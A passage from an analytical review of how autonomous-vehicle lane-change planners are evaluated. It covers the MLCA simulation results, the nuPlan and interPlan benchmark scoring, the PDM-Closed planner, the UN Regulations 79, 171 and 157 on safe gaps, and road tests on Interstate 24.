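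The rules can also send the car away from its exit. Suppose the car is in the middle of three lanes, its exit is on the right, both sides are clear and it can no longer wait. Rule 2 checks the left first, so the car moves left. It stays in Moving Left until it runs out of lanes, returns to Idle, and then crosses to the right lane, making three lane changes when it needed only one. A working version would presumably fix this, but its rules would then differ from these.

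The written description doesn't match the pseudocode either. In the description, a waiting car returns to Idle only when it no longer needs to move. A car waiting for a gap to reach an exit would then keep waiting until it had passed the exit.

### The lane-change counts

Abtahi and Azim tested MLCA in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on roads imported from OpenStreetMap. They simulated 100 cars over a distance of 20 km and ran each scenario 100 times. One scenario had one automated car, and the other had three. They compared MLCA with several existing lane-change models and with no algorithm. The table gives the approximate number of lane changes by the 20 km mark.

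| Method | One automated car | Three automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 8 | 20 |
| IDM/LC (the Intelligent Driver Model plus a lane-change rule) | 6 | 13 |
| LC2017 | 5 | 14 |
| MOBIL | 4 | 13 |
| Continuous (gradual sideways adjustments) | 4 | 12 |
| MLCA | 4 | 13 |

The abstract lists LC2017 and MOBIL as the models for comparison and reports "substantial reductions in lane changes and collisions". Elsewhere, the paper puts the reduction in lane changes at about 50 percent in one scenario and 33 percent in the other. The counts show reductions of that size only when MLCA is compared with no algorithm, where lane changes fall from 8 to 4 and from 20 to 13. Compared with LC2017, the reductions are 20 percent and 7 percent. Compared with MOBIL there is no reduction, and the Continuous model did slightly better than MLCA with three cars.

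The no-algorithm car is a poor baseline because it was probably running LC2013. SUMO always needs some lane-change model, and *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, a page of its manual, gives LC2013 as the default. The manual lists only two other models, SL2015 and DK2008. It doesn't list MOBIL or LC2017, which Abtahi and Azim describe as a successor to LC2013, so it isn't clear what code produced the rows for those two models.

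Eight lane changes in 20 km is also a lot. At the rate of the commuters filmed in Virginia, a driver would make about 4.5 over that distance, and the commuter who changed lanes most often would make about 6. The roads differ, so this comparison is rough, but the MLCA car seems to change lanes about as often as an ordinary driver. The reduction comes from comparing it with a car that changes lanes unusually often.

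The difference of one lane change may also be due to chance. Abtahi and Azim call the figures sample results and don't report their spread. If 5 and 4 are averages over 100 runs, the difference is probably real, because chance would move each average by only about 0.2. If they come from single runs, the difference is not meaningful.

If MLCA's 13 lane changes with three cars are a total, each car averaged 4.3, slightly more than the single car made. Abtahi and Azim interpret the result as showing that MLCA makes good use of several automated cars, but none of its four signals carries a message from another car.

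SUMO can produce fewer lane changes without a new algorithm. According to its manual, the lcSpeedGain setting controls how eagerly a car changes lanes to go faster, and setting it to 0 stops these lane changes. A separate setting, lcAssertive, controls the gaps a car accepts. At 2, the car accepts gaps half as long as it normally would. These settings roughly correspond to MOBIL's threshold and safety limit, so varying them separately would show which matters more for safety, at least among simulated drivers.

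### The collision counts

Abtahi and Azim report about seven collisions per 100 runs when no algorithm is used. They rank MLCA lowest, IDM/LC second lowest, and MOBIL and LC2017 slightly higher. They describe the Continuous model's result as "either not provided or negligible". If it was negligible, the Continuous model may have been safer than MLCA.

Seven collisions are too few to show which method is safer. MLCA's advantage over no algorithm would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if there had been no collisions in its 100 runs. The differences between the algorithms are even smaller, and chance could easily explain them.

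Taken at face value, the ranking is evidence against treating fewer lane changes as safer driving. With one automated car, IDM/LC made six lane changes, more than any other algorithm, but had the second-fewest collisions. MOBIL made four, the same as MLCA, and had more collisions than IDM/LC. IDM/LC may have done well partly because the Intelligent Driver Model keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which prevents rear-end collisions whether or not the car changes lanes.

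The simulated collision rate is also unrealistically high. If only the automated car's collisions count, seven collisions in 100 trips of 20 km is about 5,600 per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles on US roads. If collisions among all 100 cars count and each car drove the full distance, the rate is about 56 per million miles, or about 27 times the US rate.

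Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that they minimised lane changes "without addressing collision avoidance, time considerations, or travel duration". They still conclude that the drop in collisions confirms the algorithm's effect on safety, and they give shorter trips as a reason for using it. Neither claim fits well with this limitation. A car that follows a truck at 72 km/h for the full 20 km, when it could have driven at 80, arrives about 1 minute 40 seconds later. That delay may be acceptable if the trip is safer, but the experiment did not measure the delay or reliably measure safety.

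### Whether simulated drivers can crash

Whether cars collide in a simulation depends mostly on the rules their drivers follow. SUMO's default driver goes as fast as possible while always being able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner of the German Aerospace Center give the underlying condition in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (2024). The distance to the car ahead must be at least

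vτ + (v² − V²) / 2b,

where v is the driver's own speed, V the speed of the car ahead, τ the time gap the driver wants to keep, and b the braking rate. In the truck example (v = 30 and V = 20 metres per second), with a time gap of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², the fast car needs about 72 metres but has only 50.

Simulated drivers who keep to this rule shouldn't crash because, unlike human drivers, they always know each other's exact position and speed. A researcher has to introduce some fault to get collisions. The *Safety* page of SUMO's manual lists several ways to do this, including making drivers follow too closely or accept smaller gaps, and switching off the safety checks from an outside program. Abtahi and Azim got collisions, so something in their setup must have broken the rule, but they don't report these settings. If the settings differed between methods, the collision counts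 may reflect those differences instead of the lane changes.

SUMO can record a collision between cars that never touch. By default, it records one whenever the gap between two cars in a lane falls below a minimum, normally 2.5 metres, because the default driver is never supposed to get that close. It then moves the car behind to the next stretch of its route, so no pile-up follows. A user can change a setting to count only cars that touch. Sideswipes, the crashes that a car avoids most directly by staying in its lane, are harder to detect. Alms and colleagues found that SUMO didn't detect side collisions, and even after they added their own check, most of those in their tests appeared as front or rear collisions.

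Alms and colleagues also measured how much the choice of driver model affects collisions. They simulated many cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane in front of a faster one, and repeated them with five models of the driver behind. At speeds up to 60 km/h, SUMO's driver model collided in 3.3 percent of the cut-ins, and a human-driver model from UN Regulation No. 157 collided in 25.5 percent. At 70 to 130 km/h, the figures were 9.9 and 26.9 percent. The car cutting in behaved the same way each time, so the difference came from the model of the driver behind.

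SUMO's simulated driver does so well because it reacts the moment the other car starts to move over. SUMO's lane-change model can also adjust the speed of both cars to make room. Real drivers in the 100-Car Study took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average to reach the brake. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11 to 17 metres in that time. A simulation without this delay makes a bad lane change look safer than it is, so it would understate the benefit of avoiding one.

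Simulators that learn driving from recorded traffic have a different problem. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes a run of SMART, a learned model that had the top score for realism in a traffic simulation competition. At a large junction with traffic lights, cars turning left did not give way to oncoming cars, and several collided within two seconds. A planner tested in such traffic could have collisions that have little to do with how it drives.

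Researchers can assess safety without counting simulated crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) simulates junctions in Leeds in SUMO, with traffic volumes matched to real ones, and uses the conflicts between vehicles to estimate how often crashes would happen. More simply, Abtahi and Azim could have compared the gaps ahead and behind in the target lane at each lane change with the gaps that safe braking would have required. The SUMO manual describes an output file that records both. Doing this for MLCA and MOBIL would show whether MLCA's four lane changes were any safer than MOBIL's four.

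### What other researchers take the count to show

Other planner papers also count lane changes, but they disagree about what the count means. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested planners in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and reported average lane changes per run, speed and the share of runs without a collision. As training for one planner, which learned by trial and error, grew from 20,000 to 50,000 steps, its lane changes on the main highway test fell from 9.0 to 4.5 per run and its collision-free runs rose from 63 to 89 percent. The researchers interpret the fall in lane changes as a sign of more stable and cautious driving. But the planner also slowed from about 28 to 27 metres per second, and longer training may have improved its driving in other ways, so the fall in lane changes may not explain the drop in collisions.

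Their other results suggest that it wasn't. They also let two small language models drive, and both almost never changed lanes. On a second highway test, one finished 94 percent of its runs without a collision, at an average speed barely above 20 metres per second. On a merging test, the other made 0.01 lane changes per run and finished only 31 percent of its runs without a collision. Anvar and colleagues note that the language models often avoided collisions by slowing down or doing nothing, because a car at the lowest possible speed meets fewer others in this simulator.

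*LA-RL* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, treating lane changes as a way to drive more efficiently. Its planner, also tested in highway-env, combines a language model with a controller that enforces safe distances. In training, the planner earns a reward for changing lanes to find more space, but loses it if it starts to weave. The table shows four of the planners in medium traffic. The last column divides the average number of lane changes by the average distance covered.

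| Planner | Runs without a collision | Lane changes per run | Average distance | Lane changes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 98% | 3.80 | 1,113 m | 3.4 |
| DQN (MLP) | 24% | 3.72 | 439 m | 8.5 |
| PPO (Attention) | 22% | 0.26 | 200 m | 1.3 |
| SO-DM | 3% | 0.08 | 119 m | 0.7 |

The safest planner made the most lane changes per run. But a planner that crashes early has little time to change lanes, so its count can be low. Per kilometre, DQN (MLP) changed lanes two and a half times as often as LA-RL and crashed far more, but SO-DM, which hardly changed lanes, did worst of the four. Neither measure ranks these planners by safety, and LA-RL's advantage may come more from its distance controller than from how it handles lanes.

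In *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025) take fewer lane changes to mean a smoother path. They don't report the number of lane changes as a result, but their planner loses reward in training for changing lanes often. A separate part of the reward covers safety. It penalises collisions and encourages the car to leave a dangerous area, if necessary by changing lanes. The same lane change can therefore lower the reward for comfort and raise it for safety, a difference that a count of lane changes doesn't show.

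*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) counts lane changes to describe how a whole stream of traffic behaves. It compares traffic in which automated cars have learned to pursue their own interests with traffic in which they lack this control. The automated cars changed lanes less, but the human drivers around them changed lanes more as they adapted and looked for better lanes. A slow car in Tesla's Sloth profile could also lead the drivers behind it to change lanes more, which a count of only the automated cars' lane changes would miss.

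## nuPlan and interPlan: how a planner that never changes lanes is scored

PDM-Closed, a planner from the University of Tübingen, goes further than MLCA and never changes lanes. A version of it won the 2023 nuPlan Planning Challenge, an international competition run by the robotaxi developer Motional. If lane-change frequency were used as a proxy for safety, PDM-Closed would get a perfect score.

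### How nuPlan scores fifteen seconds of driving

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark behind the competition. Motional's drivers recorded 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, excluding night and heavy rain. Each test starts from a recorded moment and runs for up to 15 seconds. The planner receives the positions of nearby road users and plans a path ten times a second.

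The competition had three tests. In the open-loop test, the planner only has to predict what the human driver did, and its plan doesn't affect the scene. In the two closed-loop tests, the simulated ego vehicle follows the plan. In the non-reactive test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. In the reactive test, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model along their lanes. They can brake for the ego vehicle, but they hardly ever cut in front of it.

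The closed-loop score for a scene is

multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. The planner gets the full mark for time to collision if that time never falls below 0.95 seconds. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route divided by the distance the human driver covered, up to a maximum of 1. The multipliers cut the whole score to zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle or a person, leaves the road, drives more than 6 metres against the traffic, or covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance.

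The benchmark's manual, nuPlan (2023), lists no metric that counts lane changes, even among the figures it displays but does not score, such as mean speed. Lane changes affect the score only indirectly.

In the first section's truck example, suppose the left lane is empty. The human driver pulls out at once, accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared to 30 metres per second, and covers about 417 metres in 15 seconds. A planner that stays behind the truck covers 300 metres, so its progress is 0.72, and it scores 0.91 if everything else is perfect. A planner that overtakes scores 1 if all goes well and 0 if it causes a collision, so it has the better average if it crashes in fewer than about 9 percent of its attempts. Human drivers crash in roughly one lane change in a million or fewer, so a planner can crash tens of thousands of times more often than they do and still outscore one that stays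 behind the truck.

Under the fault rules, a side collision counts against the ego vehicle only if the ego vehicle was not fully inside one lane, so a car that always keeps to its lane is almost never blamed for one. Being hit from behind never counts against it. The time-to-collision check covers vehicles ahead and crossing, plus those alongside while the car is between lanes or in an intersection, but not a vehicle coming up from behind. A planner could pull out in front of the fast car in the truck example, get hit squarely on the rear bumper, and lose no points for the collision. Rear collisions are excluded because a replayed car can't brake and would run into any planner that drove more slowly than the human did. But the exclusion also means the score misses the danger from vehicles approaching from behind, which is what makes many lane changes dangerous.

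Lane changes also enter through the choice of scenes. Karnchanachari and colleagues sort the competition's scenes into 14 types, one of which begins as the human driver starts to change lanes. Two simple planners that they tested show the effect in reactive traffic:

| Planner | All scenes | Scenes where the human changed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, which follows a lane's centre line | 0.76 | 0.59 |
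| UrbanDriver, which learned to imitate human drivers | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The lane follower scores highest overall but is beaten in scenes where the human driver changed lanes. The published averages fit a rule that weights each scene type equally, so these scenes make up only about 7 percent of the total. Even a perfect score on them would have raised the IDM planner's result by only 0.03. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their "metrics reward conservative driving" and that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in the reactive test, because the cars around it use a similar model.

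### The winning planner

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, a planner that finds the centre line of its current lane and generates several candidate paths, each with a different target speed and a sideways offset of up to 1 metre. It simulates each candidate, scores it with a metric close to nuPlan's own, and drives the best one. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports that if every candidate breaks a rule, the planner brakes and stays where it is. A 1-metre offset is enough to get past a badly parked car, but not to reach the next lane, whose centre is about 3.5 metres away.

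The version that won the competition, PDM-Hybrid, adds a learned model that adjusts only the later part of the planned path. This helps in the open-loop test, where the planner has to predict the human's path several seconds ahead, but it leaves the driving unchanged. Dauner and colleagues report scores of 93 out of 100 in each closed-loop test and 83 in the open-loop test, which put their team first of 25. (Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023) says that fifty teams took part.)

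The planner lost little by staying in its lane. In the reactive test, Karnchanachari and colleagues report an average progress score of 0.885 for the planner and 0.882 for the team in second place. The planner avoided causing a collision in about 99 percent of scenes, compared with 96.5 percent for the runner-up.

### Why staying in lane is right for most of these scenes

Staying in lane is usually what a good driver would do for the next 15 seconds, so the benchmark isn't necessarily broken. At 30 mph, a car covers an eighth of a mile in that time. The commuters filmed in Virginia made 0.36 lane changes per mile, and about a third of those changes were mandatory. At that rate, about one scene in 22 would contain a lane change, and one in 67 a mandatory one. A planner that scored zero on every scene with a mandatory lane change and 100 on all the others would still average 98.5. These figures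 are rough because city streets differ from the commuters' highways.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) looked for scenes in which PDM-Closed scored poorly because it never changes lanes. (Hallgarten also worked on PDM-Closed.) In Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, they found 51 in which the planner scored below 60. In 20 of these, the simulation was faulty; for example, a car started off the road. In 8 more, a simulated car did something dangerous, such as running a red light. The planner made basic errors in 13, collided with pedestrians replayed from the recording in 6, and collided at merges in 4. None of the 51 required it to negotiate a lane change with another driver.

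They then examined every scene labelled as a lane change in which the planner scored below 90. It lost points because it got stuck in a pick-up zone, drove uncomfortably or made slow progress. The human drivers changed lanes in these scenes but could have followed their route without doing so.

Being able to change lanes can even lower a planner's score. On Val14, the IDM planner scored 77, but it scored 75 when Hallgarten and colleagues added MOBIL so that it could change lanes. Their implementation of MOBIL may explain part of the drop, but there was clearly little to gain from changing lanes in ordinary scenes.

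Real trips last much longer than the 15-second scenes. At the commuters' rate, a 10 km trip includes about 0.75 mandatory lane changes on average, so more than half of such trips would have at least one. A planner that never changes lanes could therefore score 98 on the scenes and still miss its route on about half of those trips.

### Scenes in which the route requires a lane change

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to test this. They altered nuPlan scenes to make 80 new ones, ten of each of eight types. In five of the types they added a construction zone, an accident, pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, a parked vehicle that the car can edge around, or a parked vehicle that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane.

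In the other three scenario types, interPlan moves the destination so that the route requires at least one lane change, and in one scene three. It places vehicles along each lane at most 100 metres apart for light traffic, 50 for medium and 33 for heavy. Some of these vehicles brake as soon as the ego vehicle starts to enter their lane, while assertive ones react only once it is fully in. The planner's input doesn't show which vehicles are assertive.

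interPlan uses nuPlan's scoring with two additions. The weighted average also includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes, and a car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. The table gives the results for PDM-Closed and four rivals. DTPP is the joint-best of the learned planners. The last column shows Hallgarten and colleagues' own planner, in which the language model Llama-7B chooses a manoeuvre once a second and PDM-Closed carries it out.

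| | PDM-Closed | IDM | IDM + MOBIL | DTPP | Llama-7B + PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 | 21 | 18 | 27 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 66 | 66 | 44 | 48 |
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 93 |
| Overtaking via the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 61 | 71 | 40 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 61 | 21 | 36 | 48 |
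| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 61 | 70 | 34 | 80 |
| **All interPlan scenes** | 42 | 31 | 31 | 25 | 53 |
| Reached the goal lane* | 0% | 0% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| No collision* | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% | 87% |

*In the 30 lane-change scenes only.

PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on interPlan, where it never reached the goal lane in the lane-change scenarios. It still scored 62 in those scenarios at each of the three traffic densities, because it drove smoothly and legally in the wrong lane. Those three scores account for 186 of its 335 points across interPlan's eight scenario types, so it earned more than half of its total in scenes where it failed at the main task.

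IDM with MOBIL got into the correct lane about half the time, more often than any other planner, but collided in six of the 30 scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute some of the collisions to the steering software, which made the car swing from side to side while merging. In others, the planner expected a vehicle approaching from behind to brake, and it didn't. MOBIL's braking prediction is wrong when an assertive driver doesn't react until the lane change is over.

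Its score was 21 in medium traffic, against about 70 in light and heavy traffic, probably because most of the collisions happened to fall in the medium group. Each type has ten scenes, so one collision can lower the score by up to 10 points, and small differences in the table mean little.

At first sight, these results support the argument for changing lanes less. The two planners that never changed lanes had no collisions in the lane-change scenes, and every planner that did change lanes had some. But the number of lane changes doesn't explain how many. Four learned planners reached the goal lane about equally often:

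| Planner | Reached the goal lane | Scenes with a collision (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 33% | 2 |
| GameFormer | 30% | 4 |
| UrbanDriver | 30% | 16 |
| PDM-Open | 40% | 17 |

Some of the collisions may have had other causes, since these planners also left the road in many scenes. Still, planners with similar success at changing lanes had collision counts that differed by a factor of eight. The difference comes mainly from how risky each lane change was, which a count of lane changes would not measure.

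### What never changing lanes costs

If a car finishes in the wrong lane and only misses an exit, it has to take a detour. According to the estimate from the filmed commuters, a 2 km detour adds about as much crash risk as 26 average lane changes, but perhaps only slightly more than one of the riskiest, made with another vehicle close by or approaching quickly. In those cases, missing the exit is roughly as safe as forcing a way in. So a planner should change lanes to reach its exit when the gap is ordinary and may reasonably miss the exit when the gap is poor, but PDM-Closed misses it in both cases.

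Never changing lanes lowers a planner's score more when something is blocking the lane. At the accident sites, PDM-Closed stopped behind the crashed vehicles, stayed there, and scored 0. On a real road, other drivers would then have to brake or change lanes to avoid the stopped car. This risk would not count under nuPlan's rules, because a car hit from behind is never at fault.

DTPP did better at the accident sites because in at least one scene it made the mandatory lane change before reaching the stopped vehicles, while there was still room to choose a gap.

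### Planners since 2024

Learned planners have caught up with PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a planner trained by trial and error in simulation scored 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, making it the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the simple reacting cars with more realistic ones, and rule-based planners lose their advantage. This supports the suspicion that those planners had benefited from traffic that behaved much as they did.

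Progress on interPlan is harder to judge, because the same planner gets very different scores in different papers. The table below uses three pages from Wizwand, a website that collects published results: *Motion Planning on interPlan (interPlan Metric)*, *Planning on nuPlan interPlan* and *Motion Planning on interPlan*.

| Leading planner | Date | Its score | PDM-Closed in the same comparison | Diffusion Planner in the same comparison |
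|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 | May 2025 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 50.1 |
| BIBeR-CV | December 2025 | 60.1 | 41.9 | 25.8 |
| Mosaic | April 2026 | 54.3 | 41.2 | 24.7 |

PDM-Closed scores 42 or 70 depending on the comparison, and *AGENTS-LLM* gives it 52. The first comparison uses a differently labelled metric from the other two, which probably explains part of the gap. Scores are mainly useful for comparing planners within a row, where newer planners score 3 to 18 points higher than the lane follower. The highest interPlan score on Wizwand's *Trajectory Planning* page is 74, by RAD-LAD.

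*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave PDM-Closed perfect knowledge of where other vehicles would go, but its interPlan score rose only from 42.5 to 47. One would expect a small gain, because the planner can't choose to change lanes.

Some newer planners handle individual lane changes well. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents Flow Planner, which scored about 62 on interPlan, 8.9 points more than Diffusion Planner. In one nuPlan scene, Flow Planner began a lane change, detected a vehicle approaching fast from behind and aborted. Hallgarten and colleagues had listed aborting a lane change among the skills earlier planners lacked, along with matching speed to a gap in advance and getting other drivers to make room.

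But an interPlan total can't show how reliably a planner makes the lane changes its route requires. If PDM-Closed got past every obstacle perfectly but never reached a goal lane, it would score (5 × 100 + 3 × 62) / 8, or about 86, which is higher than any of the totals above. An improvement of 15 points doesn't have to come from lane changes either. Raising PDM-Closed's scores for construction zones, accidents and overtaking to 50 each would be enough.

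Newer tests add difficult scenes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) creates 80 by adding each of eight kinds of rare but survivable conflict to ten interPlan scenes. An evaluator interested in lane changes would learn more from two figures that interPlan already records, the share of required lane changes completed and the share of those scenes with a collision. Both figures are needed, since PDM-Closed had no collisions in those scenes.

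## The UN safe-gap rule and road tests of assisted lane changes

nuPlan does not penalise a planner when another car hits it from behind. UN vehicle regulations deal with that danger directly. Before an assisted or automated lane change, the car must have a minimum distance to any vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane. The regulations don't limit how many lane changes a car makes, so in the formula n × p + s they act mainly on p, the risk of each one. They apply in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States.

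### The distance formula

The formula comes from *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018). The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules.

distance = (v₂ − v₁) × 0.4 s + (v₂ − v₁)² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v₁ × 1 s

Here v₁ is the ego vehicle's speed and v₂ is the new follower's. If the new follower is closer than this distance when the ego vehicle's front tyre reaches the lane marking, the system must cancel the lane change.

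The first term is the gap lost in the 0.4 seconds before the new follower brakes. The second is the gap lost while it brakes at 3 m/s² to the ego vehicle's speed. The third is the minimum gap that must remain, equal to the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second.

| Ego vehicle and new follower | Lost before braking | Lost during braking | Must remain | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
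| 100 and 130 km/h | 3.3 m | 11.6 m | 27.8 m | 43 m |
| 50 and 50 km/h | 0 | 0 | 13.9 m | 14 m |
| Truck example, 72 and 108 km/h | 4.0 m | 16.7 m | 20.0 m | 41 m |

The 50-metre gap in the truck example is too short, because the fast car comes 30 metres closer while the ego vehicle signals. The car would have to be about 71 metres back when the indicator comes on.

### What the numbers assume about the other driver

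Few drivers can brake within 0.4 seconds of a surprise, and those in the 100-Car Study needed 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average. The rule's 0.4 seconds is realistic only because it is counted from when the tyre reaches the line. By then, the indicator has been on for 3 seconds and the car has already been moving sideways.

The United Nations made this condition explicit in Regulation No. 171, the newer rule for assistance systems. The 0.4-second figure applies only if the car's sensors had the approaching vehicle's full width in view for at least one second of the sideways movement, presumably because that vehicle's driver could then see the movement too. Otherwise it is 1.4 seconds, which raises the distance in the table's first row from 43 to 51 metres.

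The rule leaves some room for inattention by the driver behind. In the first row, a driver who started braking 1.4 seconds after the crossing instead of 0.4 would end up 19 metres behind the ego vehicle rather than 28. One who waited 3.7 seconds would barely avoid hitting it.

Braking at 3 m/s² is firm, though gentler than MOBIL's limit of 4 m/s². The formula accounts for only the new follower. If a third car is close behind the follower, its driver has to brake too, perhaps harder.

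Regulation No. 79 also caps the approaching vehicle's speed in the formula at 130 km/h. On a German autobahn without a speed limit, a car may approach at 180 km/h. The formula would require a gap of 119 metres if it used that speed, but the regulation requires only 43 metres, the same as at 130 km/h. With that gap, the approaching driver would have to brake at about 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, to avoid a collision. Regulation No. 171 has no such cap for vehicles that the sensors have detected.

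The one-second remainder makes up about two-thirds of the distance in the first row and all of it in the second. It assumes that the ego vehicle won't brake hard straight after the lane change. If it did, a driver one second behind with an ordinary reaction time would probably hit it. Regulation No. 171 partly covers this. When the follower has too little room, the ego vehicle may not brake harder for at least 2 seconds after the lane change, unless it is responding to the road or to other road users, which covers most reasons it would have to brake.

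Much of the required distance is still a safety margin. The United Nations' Regulation No. 157 for automated driving also sets a standard for when another vehicle cuts in front of an automated car. At the speeds in the first row, the automated car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle enters its lane about 9 metres ahead. When the automated car itself cuts in front of another vehicle, it must leave a gap of at least 43 metres.

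### An empty lane may not count as empty

A car can only apply the formula to vehicles it can detect. Regulation No. 79 requires sensors that can detect a motorcycle at least 55 metres behind in the next lane. The system must also allow for a car approaching at 130 km/h beyond that range. With 55-metre sensors, it normally can't change lanes below about 85 km/h, so it could not pull out from behind the truck at 72 km/h even if the left lane were empty. To do so, it would need sensors with a range of about 70 metres.

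Oddly, the car may still change lanes below that speed if it has detected a vehicle far enough back in the target lane. Presumably a visible slow vehicle would keep any fast one behind it from reaching the car.

Regulation No. 157 is stricter about what the sensors can't detect, because nobody in an automated car has to check the mirror. The table compares the three regulations.

| | No. 79 | No. 171 (original version) | No. 157 |
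|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's role | Holds the wheel | Supervises throughout | May do other things |
| Who starts a lane change | The driver | The driver, or the system once the driver confirms | The system |
| Assumed speed of an unseen vehicle | 130 km/h or the national limit | The speed limit, up to 130 km/h | The speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h |
| Clear view needed behind at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 | 43 m (sensors must reach 55 m) | 43 m | 81 m |

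### Who may start a lane change in 2026

Under Regulation No. 79, the driver starts the lane change by switching on the indicator and must be holding the wheel when the tyre reaches the line. If the tyre doesn't reach the line within 5 seconds, the system cancels the lane change, so it has little time to wait for a better gap. Regulation No. 171 normally allows 7 seconds.

Regulation No. 171 also lets the system propose a lane change and carry it out once the driver agrees. The original version, in force since September 2024, left the rules for lane changes that the system starts by itself blank. *UN R171* (2024), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a first set of amendments that allows them, which the UN forum has since adopted. The website also lists a separate amendment that deletes references to system-initiated manoeuvres, so that nobody would read the regulation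 as already permitting them. This separate amendment presumably applies to the original version. The manoeuvres a car may perform therefore depend on the version under which its manufacturer obtained approval.

The UN working party on automated vehicles sent a second set of amendments to a vote scheduled for June 2026. In the discussion beforehand, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative worried that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that new versions added uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data.

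The reporting rules in Regulation No. 171 won't supply much of that data for lane changes. Manufacturers must report the distance driven and any crash in which someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar restraint went off, but most lane-change crashes are milder than that. The annual report also doesn't have to include the number of lane changes, so regulators can't use it to calculate a crash rate per lane change.

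Regulation No. 157 lets the system decide to change lanes, but its limits depend on the reason for the change. The car should aim not to make anyone slow down, particularly when the change isn't urgent, as when overtaking. Where traffic makes it necessary, the car may make others brake at up to 3 m/s². If the driver fails to take over when asked and the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, it may use smaller, riskier gaps, because staying in lane has become dangerous too. For a move towards a slower lane at the speeds in the first row, the minimum gap can then fall from 43 to about 23 metres.

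A later supplement to Regulation No. 157, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as adopted, allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. Heavy vehicles may change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for every type of vehicle. This should keep automated trucks from changing lanes on stretches of autobahn without a general speed limit.

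In June 2026 the forum also approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the new regulation, No. 185, covers cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

### Six cars on Interstate 24

American cars don't have to meet any of these distances, so testing them can show what manufacturers choose when no rule applies. Mattas and colleagues (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University, spent a week in the autumn of 2024 driving six cars along a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Each car carried a safety driver, a passenger taking notes and equipment that recorded its exact position.

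Five of the cars could change lanes by themselves when the driver asked. One of the five could also suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm, and another could start one without asking. The sixth car's lane-change feature didn't work on that road. The researchers identified 692 lane changes, some made by the systems and some by the drivers.

Each system changed lanes in almost the same way every time, while the human drivers varied more. Four systems took about 7 seconds or longer. The fifth, the only one that asked for confirmation, took about 5 seconds and moved sideways faster than most of the human drivers. The researchers think it was designed to finish before the traffic around it could change. Nobody in the cars complained that it felt unsafe.

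The experiment measured safety margins by having one car change lanes in front of another test car in the target lane. Human drivers and systems made 161 lane changes with the test car less than 100 metres behind, but only three cars made enough of them to analyse. The car that could start lane changes by itself wasn't one of the three, so the experiment can't show whether system-initiated changes leave enough room, which was Norway's concern.

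All three systems made some lane changes with less than the distance set in Regulation No. 171, and so did the human drivers. The system in Car C kept to the distance more often than the other two.

The comparison used the 1.4-second version of the formula and measured the gap when the car began to move sideways, whereas the regulation measures it when the tyre reaches the line. The two tests are equivalent if the tyre reaches the line one second later, because one more second of reaction time adds exactly the distance that the follower closes in that second. If the tyre takes longer, the researchers' test is more lenient than the regulation. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026), which uses LiDAR on public roads to study cars approved under Regulation No. 79, measures the gap at the line.

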